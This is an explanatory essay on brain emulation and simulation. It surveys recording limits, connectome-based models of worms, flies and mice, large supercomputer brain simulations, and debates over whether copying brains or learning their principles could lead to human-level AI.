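Electrodes avoid the scattering but have to go into the tissue, and each one detects spikes only from neurons within about 0.13 millimetres. Covering a mouse brain would take about 130,000 electrodes, each with some 800 neurons in range, far too many to tell apart by the shapes of their spikes. Software of the time could separate perhaps ten neurons per electrode, so recording the whole mouse brain would take 7.5 million electrodes. At the same ratio, a human brain would need 8.6 billion.

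Marblestone and colleagues guessed that an animal could tolerate losing 1% of its brain volume to hardware. 7.5 million wires would fit within that limit if each were about 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Volume alone therefore doesn't rule out the idea, but that leaves the problem of making that many separate wires and getting them into place without cutting blood vessels.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain is permanently out of reach, but "permanently" seems too strong. The 2013 analysis found that every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude, but it covered only the mouse and found no law of physics that forbids the goal. The difference hardly matters for planning, since nobody has a workable design even for the mouse.

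### Kurzweil's robots in the capillaries

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil proposed getting around these limits by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to scan nearby neurons and transmit the results over a wireless network. He expected the technology to arrive in the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden, writing in Boing Boing (2011), quotes him as predicting robots in the brain by the late 2020s and routine scans of a person's brain in molecular detail by the late 2030s.

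Going through the capillaries makes some sense. Capillaries in the brain are typically less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, so most neurons are close enough to one for an electrode inside it to record them, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest threading flexible wires through them. Kurzweil's robots are harder to defend, because they would be 7 to 8 micrometres wide, while the narrowest capillaries are 3 to 4. Red blood cells squeeze through by changing shape, but a rigid machine would get stuck, and enough blocked capillaries would cause a stroke.

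According to the 2013 calculations, sending a whole mouse brain's activity out by radio would take too much power, although infrared light or ultrasound might work. Electronics inside the brain would also have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient just to sample the signals.

The closest thing anyone has built is probably "neural dust", an implant that is powered by ultrasound and sends data by changing how it reflects the sound. It has worked in the nerves and muscles of rodents. Its designers think they could shrink it to between 50 and 100 micrometres, which is still at least six times as wide as an average capillary. With three years of the 2020s left, Kurzweil's date looks far too early.

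His forecast for scanners outside the skull has already failed. He wrote that their resolution per unit of volume was doubling about every 12 months, and put the resolution of fMRI in 2005 at 1 to 3 millimetres. Eighteen doublings would have shrunk a 1-millimetre voxel to 16 micrometres by 2023, about the size of a single cell body. The 0.56-millimetre scans published that year have voxels only about six times smaller by volume than a 1-millimetre voxel, or 150 times smaller than a 3-millimetre one. The trend could not have continued anyway, because water molecules drift during a scan, which limits ordinary MRI to about 40 micrometres however good the machine is.

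Kurzweil was more accurate about methods that open the skull. He described a camera in development that might one day image the voltage of a thousand neurons at once, and voltage imaging has since captured many times that number, though in fish larvae. Even so, recording bandwidth has grown only a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Annual doubling would have increased it about 130,000-fold.

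### Stanford's digital brain

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project that tries to make up for the limits of scanning brains from outside by collecting a large amount of data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. Private donors are funding the work, and Stanford would not say how much they are giving. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that one of the project's stated aims is to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders.

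Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to the model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do this in a 7-tesla MRI scanner and, in separate sessions, with a form of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and is about as fast as EEG. Stanford (2026) had introduced the new equipment that September. The scanner shows where activity occurs and MEG shows when, so the team has to combine the separate recordings afterwards.

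The plan works out to about 140 hours per person. Most fMRI studies collect no more than 10 to 20, although a few have reached 200, so the plan is unusual in collecting this much from 100 people. More hours can average out noise and cover more kinds of experience. They can't separate the thousands of neurons that share a voxel, so the recordings won't provide the strengths of individual synapses or the timing of individual spikes. In the terms used earlier, the result would be a simulation of the brain at the level of regions, which could still be very useful to doctors.

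The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how much science it will produce. A second Transmitter article, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether any such model will help them understand how brains work. A network could predict a person's scans very accurately and still be as hard to interpret as the brain it was trained on. Researchers could at least run unlimited experiments on the network, including switching off any part of it, but they would have to confirm the results in a living brain, where they can't experiment as freely.

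## Turning maps and recordings into working simulations

To turn a connectome into a running model, a modeller first chooses equations for the neurons, often the integrate-and-fire model, and then gives each connection a sign and a strength. Modellers usually infer the sign from the neurotransmitter, and they often guess the strength by multiplying the number of synapses between the two cells by a constant. In the earlier example, neuron B fires at 10. If neuron A makes six synapses onto B and each is worth 0.5, the connection's weight is +3 if A is excitatory and −3 if A is inhibitory.

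The modeller also has to supply some input, for example by making the cells that taste sugar fire 100 times a second, and adjust the unknown numbers until the output resembles a recording. The last step is to test the model on data not used in the fitting, because a model with many adjustable numbers can match the data it was fitted to even when those numbers are wrong. Suppose A and a third neuron, C, always fire together, and B's voltage rises by 6 each time. A might contribute 2 and C 4, or the other way round. Both versions fit every recording, but if an experimenter silences A, the first predicts that B's voltage will rise by 4 and the second predicts a rise of 2.

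Suitable data are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues say that very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* looks like the easiest animal to start with. Researchers published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet built a model that behaves like the worm across many situations.

Computing power was not the obstacle. A one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, as given earlier, so the worm's 302 neurons need less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The Cray-2 supercomputer, released a year before the map, could do about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. A single V100 chip can do enough operations per second for more than 250,000 such simulations.

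In a book excerpt published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung explained what was missing. Most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so models that add up inputs and fire at a threshold don't apply to them. Their responses are harder to measure than those of mouse or even human neurons. The original map also didn't show which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

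The worm is harder to simulate than its small size suggests. Its 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron may need its own model, shared only with its twin on the other side of the body. A human brain has far fewer types than neurons, so one good model could serve millions of cells. Seung concluded that wiring is relatively more informative about a human brain than about a worm's.

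Newer worm models put the neurons in a simulated body and feed the results of the body's movements back to the neurons. Zhao and colleagues (2024), for example, modelled 136 of the neurons in detail and fitted the connections so that correlations in the neurons' activity matched those in recordings. Their simulated worm wriggled towards food in a zigzag. This is only one behaviour in one setting, and a peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint about brain models, still described worm modelling as largely unsatisfying.

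### Predicting what fly circuits do

Fruit fly models have done better, partly because their builders asked narrower questions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built an integrate-and-fire model of the whole adult fly brain from the FlyWire map. They used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to classify it as excitatory or inhibitory and gave every synapse the same strength, so they had almost no parameters to fit.

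They then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others fired, including a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and are needed to start feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons would trigger the feeding movement by themselves, and tested those predictions by switching the neurons on with light in living flies. In the model, stimulating touch sensors on the antennae activated a known grooming circuit.

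The model does predict from wiring which neurons a stimulus reaches, but its predictions are little help in working out how a fly behaves over an afternoon. Its neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. An inhibitory signal can't slow down a neuron that is already silent, so the model will miss some effects of inhibition.

Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the right answer was "no effect". If 90 neurons in 100 don't trigger a movement, a model that always predicts "no effect" will score 90%.

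Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used a different method to find the unknown numbers. Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion has 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. The same small circuit repeats across the eye, so they gave all cells of one type the same properties, and all connections between the same two types the same strength per synapse. That left 734 numbers to find. They trained networks by gradient descent to estimate motion in video clips, keeping the wiring fixed and using no recordings of neurons. The trained networks' activity agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies of living flies, including which cells respond to motion in which direction.

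The training task supplied a lot of information, though a talk abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific seminars, says the method uses "only measurements of its connectivity from a dead brain". The team could choose the task because biologists already knew that these cells detect motion, but nobody can write down the equivalent task for most of the brain.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Human Progress said "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviours.

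Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, is more modest. Shiu, who works at Eon, and four colleagues connected his brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and to NeuroMechFly, a published physics model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons (the cells that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body), and moves the body accordingly.

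| Part of the behaviour | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which sensory neurons respond to food and dust | Eon's team, using published experiments |
| Whether the neurons for turning, grooming or feeding then fire | The brain model |
| How much a neuron's firing changes speed or direction | Settings that Eon's team chose by hand |
| How the legs move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
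| Vision | The visual model, with almost no effect on behaviour so far |

The brain model therefore helps select an action, and the controllers carry it out. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly, and leaves out the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements.

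The virtual fly cannot learn, because its synapses keep the same strengths however often it meets the same food. It also has no hunger or hormones to change its response, so it doesn't react differently to sugar after eating, as a real fly does.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, which attached a worm's wiring to a fly's body. The team used deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the creature walked. Other neuroscientists quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* drew the same lesson from it. Srinivas Turaga said that any random network connected this way might make the fly body walk, and that without published details nobody could tell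 whether Eon's model was more accurate than that.

The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its pieces, but Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's description is right, the sphinx isn't a copy of Eon's method, but the criticism of the walking still holds because a trained component produces the leg movements in both.

It applies less to the choice of action. Whether dust activates the grooming neurons depends on the fly's wiring, and Shiu's earlier experiments give some reason to trust the model there. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* recommended shuffling the connections and running the model again. If a shuffled brain also groomed when dusty and fed when it tasted sugar, the real wiring would have contributed nothing. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that developers have been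 using the new map of a male fly to play the video game *Doom*, and the same control would be useful there.

Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, also wants tests of the activity inside the model. Flies, for instance, track their heading with a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as they turn. A critic asked in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* whether Eon's model had shown this pattern. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

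### Fitting models to recordings

Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain, so many mouse modellers start from recordings. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching videos, including about 15 hours of recordings from eight animals. They trained a deep network to predict each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Most of the network is shared between animals, so the team could adapt it to a new mouse with a fairly short recording.

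The model also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns, which is harder than predicting responses to new video of the same kind it was trained on. The numbers it had learned for each neuron also helped predict the cell's anatomical type and some of its connections in the MICrONS map.

In the terms used earlier, this is a simulation. Its layers don't correspond to the mouse's circuits, so switching off one of its units isn't equivalent to silencing a particular neuron. The Allen Institute took the other approach and modeled 230,000 neurons in a column of mouse visual cortex, about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Each model neuron represents a type of real cell, so experimenters can silence one type and observe the rest. However, the builders had to fill in most individual connections from statistics.

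Modellers have also begun to compete on shared tests. ZAPBench, which Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A program has to predict roughly the next 30 seconds of activity from a stretch of earlier activity. The recording has only about one image a second, so the test can't check the timing of spikes. Most usefully, researchers are mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let them measure how much a connectome improves the predictions.

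Zanichelli and colleagues want brain models to be tested on how they behave in a body and respond to deliberate interference, as well as on how well they forecast brain activity. They scored existing models from 0 to 3 on each of ten features, and none did well on all of them.

### Building at full size first

Other groups tried to simulate networks as large as a mammal's brain and postponed much of the biological detail. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses. It used simple spiking neurons and ran hundreds of times slower than real time on 147,456 processors.

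Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the announcement was a "scam". IBM had been Blue Brain's partner since 2005, when it supplied a Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Markram's model neurons were much more realistic than Modha's, and each had hundreds of electrical compartments. But Seung argued in Scientific American that the accusation cast doubt on both projects, because neither had a clear test of success. Blue Brain had no cortical connectome either, and placed synapses at random where axons and dendrites touched. Experiments had already found exceptions to that rule.

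Blue Brain's main result came in 2015, when Markram and colleagues published a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It reproduced several findings from living animals and tissue slices. The model had fewer than one neuron for every two million in a human brain.

Markram had promised far more. In a 2009 lecture he said a simulated human brain was ten years away, and in 2012 he set out his plan for the Human Brain Project in the Scientific American article *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. The European Union backed the project, although many of his colleagues were unconvinced. Waldrop quotes one who called the proposal "crap" at a meeting in Bern, in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*.

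*The fly in the digital machine* (2026) summarises the history of the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about $1 billion in funding. Some 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter against it in 2014, and it closed in 2023 without reaching its goal of simulating a human brain. It left brain atlases and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and software, which researchers still use.

### Runs at mouse, monkey and human scale

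Supercomputers have since run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The table gives the size and speed of several large runs.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.6 million processor cores | 26 minutes |
| RIKEN and Jülich on the K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
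| Macaque visual areas with NEST GPU, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 V100 chips | 15 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers | 32 seconds |

The Fugaku run had far fewer neurons than the two older ones because it modelled each neuron in much more detail. Each of the machine's computers, or nodes, simulated about 62 neurons.

At the other extreme, the largest recent run, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer, or nearly 5 million neurons per node. It had about 1,160 synapses per neuron, near the bottom of the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000. An earlier Chinese project, Digital Brain, used 14,012 GPUs to simulate the same number of neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, well below that range.

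European researchers have focused on simulations that store every synapse individually. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports a simulation of 3.4 billion neurons and 38 trillion synapses on all 12,000 GPUs of Italy's LEONARDO supercomputer. By the abstract's count, that is about a quarter of the synapses in a human cortex.

News reports have since described a network the size of the whole human cortex on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Futurism reported that the team had demonstrated that such a network, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run there. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran up to 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs and extrapolated to larger networks. To do this, they had four GPUs build their shares of a larger network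 as if the rest of the machine were there, and measured the memory and time this took. They did not build the other parts or simulate spikes passing between them.

### Why the processors wait

The macaque simulation shows that arithmetic is only a small part of the difficulty. If each of its 4.1 million neurons takes 5 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond, and each synapse receives ten spikes a second at one FLOP per spike, the model needs less than 10^12 FLOP/s. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, the 32 chips could do about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, several thousand times what the model needs, yet the simulation ran 15 times slower than real time.

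CerebroSim has the same problem. It sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' combined theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Much of the delay comes from communication. In most simulators, the processors advance one time step and then wait until every spike that could affect the next step has arrived, so one slow processor holds up all the others. The messages are also too small to use the network efficiently. Feng, Lyu and colleagues measured an average of 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of about 8,000 bytes. Sending such messages one at a time would use only about 4% of the network's capacity.

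Programmers have found partial remedies. A spike takes time to travel down an axon, so CerebroSim uses the delay to bundle it with others going in the same direction. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, let processors run ahead without waiting. If a late spike arrives, the program returns the affected neurons to their earlier state and recalculates. On a model of a marmoset's brain, this was up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, the simulator the group started from, and more than 22 times as fast as NEST, a widely used simulator.

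Memory limits the size of the simulated network. In the LEONARDO run, each GPU had 64 gigabytes and held 3.1 billion synapses, or about 20 bytes for each synapse and its associated data. At that density, simulating a brain with 10^14 synapses would take about 32,000 such GPUs, and one with 10^15 would take about 320,000.

CerebroSim can avoid storing synapses by regenerating them when a spike arrives. The program draws the connections with a random number generator, which produces the same connections again when started from the same number. Izhikevich's much earlier simulation saved memory in a similar way. But this works only because the wiring is randomly generated. A program simulating a real person's brain would have to store the connections, because nobody could regenerate them from a short formula. It would also have to store every change in their strength if the model was to learn.

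### Why a human-sized network isn't a working brain

CerebroSim takes its large-scale structure from magnetic resonance imaging, including scans that trace bundles of axons between regions. These scans are too coarse to show connections between individual neurons, so the program generates those connections using statistical rules. Golosio and colleagues' largest network has random wiring, so it lacks even regional structure. It is a benchmark that tests whether the software can handle a network of that size.

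Brains learn largely by changing their synapses, so a network with the right number of synapses but random strengths contains no more knowledge of French or chess than an untrained language model. "We can't actually build brains," Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said of the JUPITER plan, according to Futurism.

These networks can still answer some scientific questions. *Multi scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) describes a model of 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses in patches of human cortex. When connections within and between areas were equally strong, the model's activity didn't match recordings from people. When the researchers strengthened the connections between areas, the activity matched both the firing of neurons in one region and how fMRI signals in different regions rise and fall together. This suggests long-range connections matter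 more than you'd expect from their number, although other changes to the model might have produced the same match.

Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the JUPITER plan, expects full-sized networks to do things that small ones can't. He may be right, and running one is the way to find out. But a new pattern of activity in a randomly wired network could come from the wiring rules as easily as from the size, and researchers would need recordings or maps from real brains to tell which. In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away, and that a human one was probably a few decades away.

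## Copying the brain or learning its principles as a route to AI

Brain research could lead to human-level AI by three routes. Engineers might copy a particular brain, neuron by neuron, without understanding how it thinks. Researchers might instead work out what each region does and write programs that do the same jobs. Or they might discover only the rules by which a brain learns and use them to train a new system from scratch.

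| Route | What researchers must understand | What they need from scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a particular brain | How each type of neuron and synapse responds and changes | Every connection in that brain and its strength, plus the molecules that affect them |
| Rebuild each region | What each region computes | Enough wiring and activity, from any number of brains, to work out and test each region's function |
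| Find the learning rules | How experience changes the brain, and which signals guide the changes | Possibly no complete map, only cell types, main pathways and measurements of changing synapses |

### Copying without understanding

The economist Robin Hanson argues for copying the brain. In *The Age of Em*, he reasons that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the few physical variables that carry the signals should be largely separate from the rest of the brain's chemistry. Artificial ears already rely on that assumption. If researchers learn how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs, they can simulate the whole brain without knowing what it is computing. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks this is more likely to work than understanding how the brain is organised, because progress on that has been so slow.

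Steven Byrnes, the physicist who disputed Cannell's wiring argument, is pessimistic about uploading a brain without reverse-engineering it. His examples in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) include the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin when a mother's young suckle. These neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes, although neither synapses nor gap junctions link them. Explaining this took about twenty years, until a 2008 model reproduced the bursts by having the cells release chemicals from their dendrites as well as their axons. A programmer who knew what the circuit was for could have written code to produce a pulse every few minutes.

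Modellers can also misjudge how long past events affect a neuron. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food later. In one part of the cortex, chemical changes begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would find the data baffling.

Human-level AI doesn't need to produce milk or avoid bad oysters. Byrnes suspects that similar slow mechanisms affect ordinary thought, for example by making an idea easier to recall if you used it three hours ago, but he offers no firm evidence. It is harder to answer his more general point, which Eve Marder also made to Carlsmith, that modellers can't tell which details matter until they know what a circuit is for.

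Better scans would help somewhat. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses using combinations of fluorescent tags to label many kinds of receptor in expanded tissue, and identifies being unable to label enough kinds as the most likely failure. Even a full set of labels would show only which molecules a synapse contains, so researchers would still need experiments on living cells to learn what those molecules do over the next eight hours.

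### Kurzweil and the complexity brake

Kurzweil (2000) describes copying as one possibility, and imagines someone in 2035 scanning his own brain and recreating it in a computer. But he mainly proposes building AI by understanding the brain's regions and reusing their methods. He argues that a region is often simpler than the neurons in it. By his account, the cerebellum repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Researchers would therefore need to understand each module, but not every copy of it.

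In *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil says that effective models of several dozen brain regions already exist. A model can match a few measurements of a region without reproducing what the region does, so the number of models doesn't measure how much work remains.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised this programme in MIT Technology Review in 2011. Kurzweil expected machines to far surpass people by 2045. Allen and Greaves replied that this would require a massive acceleration in brain science, and they saw no sign of one. Discoveries such as the lasting strengthening of synapses had come irregularly, and some had forced researchers to revise what they thought they knew. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step.

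Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake", meaning that each further step in understanding a natural system is harder because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They thought copying a brain would face the same problem, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity."

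Kurzweil replied that Allen had misdescribed his plan as simulating a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He wanted researchers to study each type of neuron, find out how the modules connect, and use what they learned to develop "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". That goal is much easier than understanding every facet of the brain, and the complexity brake is a weaker objection to it. But Kurzweil didn't show that anyone can find a region's function without first getting lost in its details.

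Neither side had a way to measure progress. AI Impacts points out that slow progress with much left to do doesn't by itself rule out reaching the goal by a given date. The biologist PZ Myers had complained in 2010 that Kurzweil talked of exponential growth in understanding without saying how much anyone understood at the start.

Large language models have weakened one part of Allen and Greaves's argument, because the models' developers had no deep theory of cognition. The online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* traces the models' core mechanisms to networks from the 1980s, followed by huge increases in size, data and computing.

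### Does a small genome mean a simple brain?

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact because the genome is small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5 × 10^8 bytes

Ray Kurzweil puts the human genome at 800 million bytes and says that removing repetition compresses it to about 50 million. He assigns half of that to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

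Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". The genome holds recipes for molecules and rules for when cells should make them, not a plan of the brain, which grows as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a small protein that would amount to about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's arithmetic. Biologists learned what RHEB does by changing it and watching several other proteins respond, and they couldn't have worked that out from its sequence. Myers also listed protein folding as unsolved. AI has since become very good at predicting a protein's shape, but knowing the shape is still far from knowing everything the protein does in a growing brain.

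Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from DNA. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that he and Myers agreed that researchers would have to examine the brain itself. Kurzweil meant only that the brain's design was simpler than people supposed when they spoke of trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) rejected that claim too, because development keeps adding information to what the genome supplies. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't show that the software it runs must be small.

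Kurzweil had already conceded much of this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains, and explained that the genome specifies processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves. The earlier figures of 60 to 600 terabytes for synaptic strengths are 2.4 to 24 million times his 25 million bytes. Most of the difference has to come from experience and chance events during growth.

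The genome argument therefore doesn't help anyone copy an adult brain. It is stronger as an argument about learning rules, since a machine could also get the information missing from the genome through experience. Myers objects that every pyramidal neuron is different and that the differences matter, but units in an artificial network also start out nearly alike and become different through training. The argument still doesn't account for the many functions of a cell's chemistry that a programmer would have to replace, or for how hard it can be to discover even a short set of rules.

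### The microprocessor experiment

Rebuilding a brain region requires working out what it does from its wiring and recordings of its activity. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' standard methods on the MOS 6502, the chip from the earlier *Donkey Kong* example. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves data between small stores called registers or to a unit that does arithmetic. A successful analysis would recover something like that description.

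Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections of 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the resulting simulation to run ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated each game as a behaviour and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control registers | How the groups work together to compute |
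| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | Their real jobs, which are general ones such as addition |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors strongly tuned to the last pixel's brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall | What the coordination was for |
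| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one area's past to predict another's future | Some real influences, such as the decoder's on the chip's status bits | It missed one real influence and suggested a link between independent parts of the decoder |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

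The test with disabled transistors shows how easily a correct result can mislead. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the printed counts must be slightly off.) A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but the chip has no parts made for any game.

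Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless recordings and could interfere with any part of the chip. Neuroscientists will never have data that good from a human brain, so collecting more data won't be enough if the methods stay the same.

The two researchers acknowledged limits to the comparison. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, brain regions may be more specialised than areas of a chip, and the simulated games ran without a player. They thought the methods would have worked better if the chip had repeated a single operation, or if the investigator had started with a theory. For example, someone who suspects that a chip contains an adder can look for one. Lappalainen's team had that advantage with the fly's motion detectors, but nobody has it for most of the cortex.

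The experiment is more encouraging for copying. A wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to produce a working chip, without any of the seven analyses. But the games came from separate memory files. Myers had made the same point in 2010, writing that a perfect emulator of an Intel processor doesn't come with a copy of *Halo*. In a brain, whatever corresponds to the game is mixed in with the wiring, much of it presumably in the synaptic strengths that today's maps don't measure.

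### Looking for the learning rules

Byrnes thinks AI researchers can skip most of this difficulty. His main example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Eve Marder's group has long had the cluster's wiring diagram but still can't fully explain how it works. Its function, however, is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can understand what is useful about it and write ordinary software that does the same.

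He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the large outer part of the cerebral cortex. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, makes predictions and chooses actions that bring reward. He is less confident about older regions such as the brainstem. An inherited reaction there might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499, and that may be the simplest explanation for why it exists. He concludes that human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm, because researchers at least know which human abilities they are trying to explain.

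*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* proposes that more than 90% of the human brain starts out useless and learns everything during life, while the rest, including the brainstem, steers the learning. If this is right, a much simpler algorithm produces most of the detail in an adult brain, just as a short training program can produce a network with billions of weights. Scanning an adult brain would then be an indirect way to find that algorithm.

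Other researchers doubt that the cortex is so uniform. CBMM's *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* reports no consensus on what a single repeated computation might be, and little evidence that uniform systems can handle abstract abilities such as language. The point about language is weaker now because large language models can handle language with stacks of nearly identical layers, but this doesn't show that the cortex is uniform.

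In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes also considered what would follow if someone found the algorithm. He gave at least a 25% chance that engineers would then need less than ten years to turn it into AI that transforms the world, and that training would cost under $10 million. Running an algorithm directly should take much less computing than simulating neurons that run it, as the slow transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 illustrates. His argument assumes that the algorithm exists, that people can understand it and that it is very different from today's deep learning. He said he didn't exactly believe all of this. The argument also doesn't help us guess when anyone will find the algorithm.

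### What neuroscience has given AI so far

Convolutional networks are the clearest case of AI borrowing from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view, and others that respond across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with the same arrangement in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks by gradient descent. The filters in these networks also respond to small areas, but every copy of a filter is exactly identical, which is convenient for engineers but not known to occur in any brain.

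In reinforcement learning, ideas have passed in both directions between computer science and the study of animals and their brains. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of conditioning in animals when they developed programs that learn from the gap between the reward they predict and the reward they get. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found support for this existing algorithm in recordings from monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fire as if they were signalling that gap.

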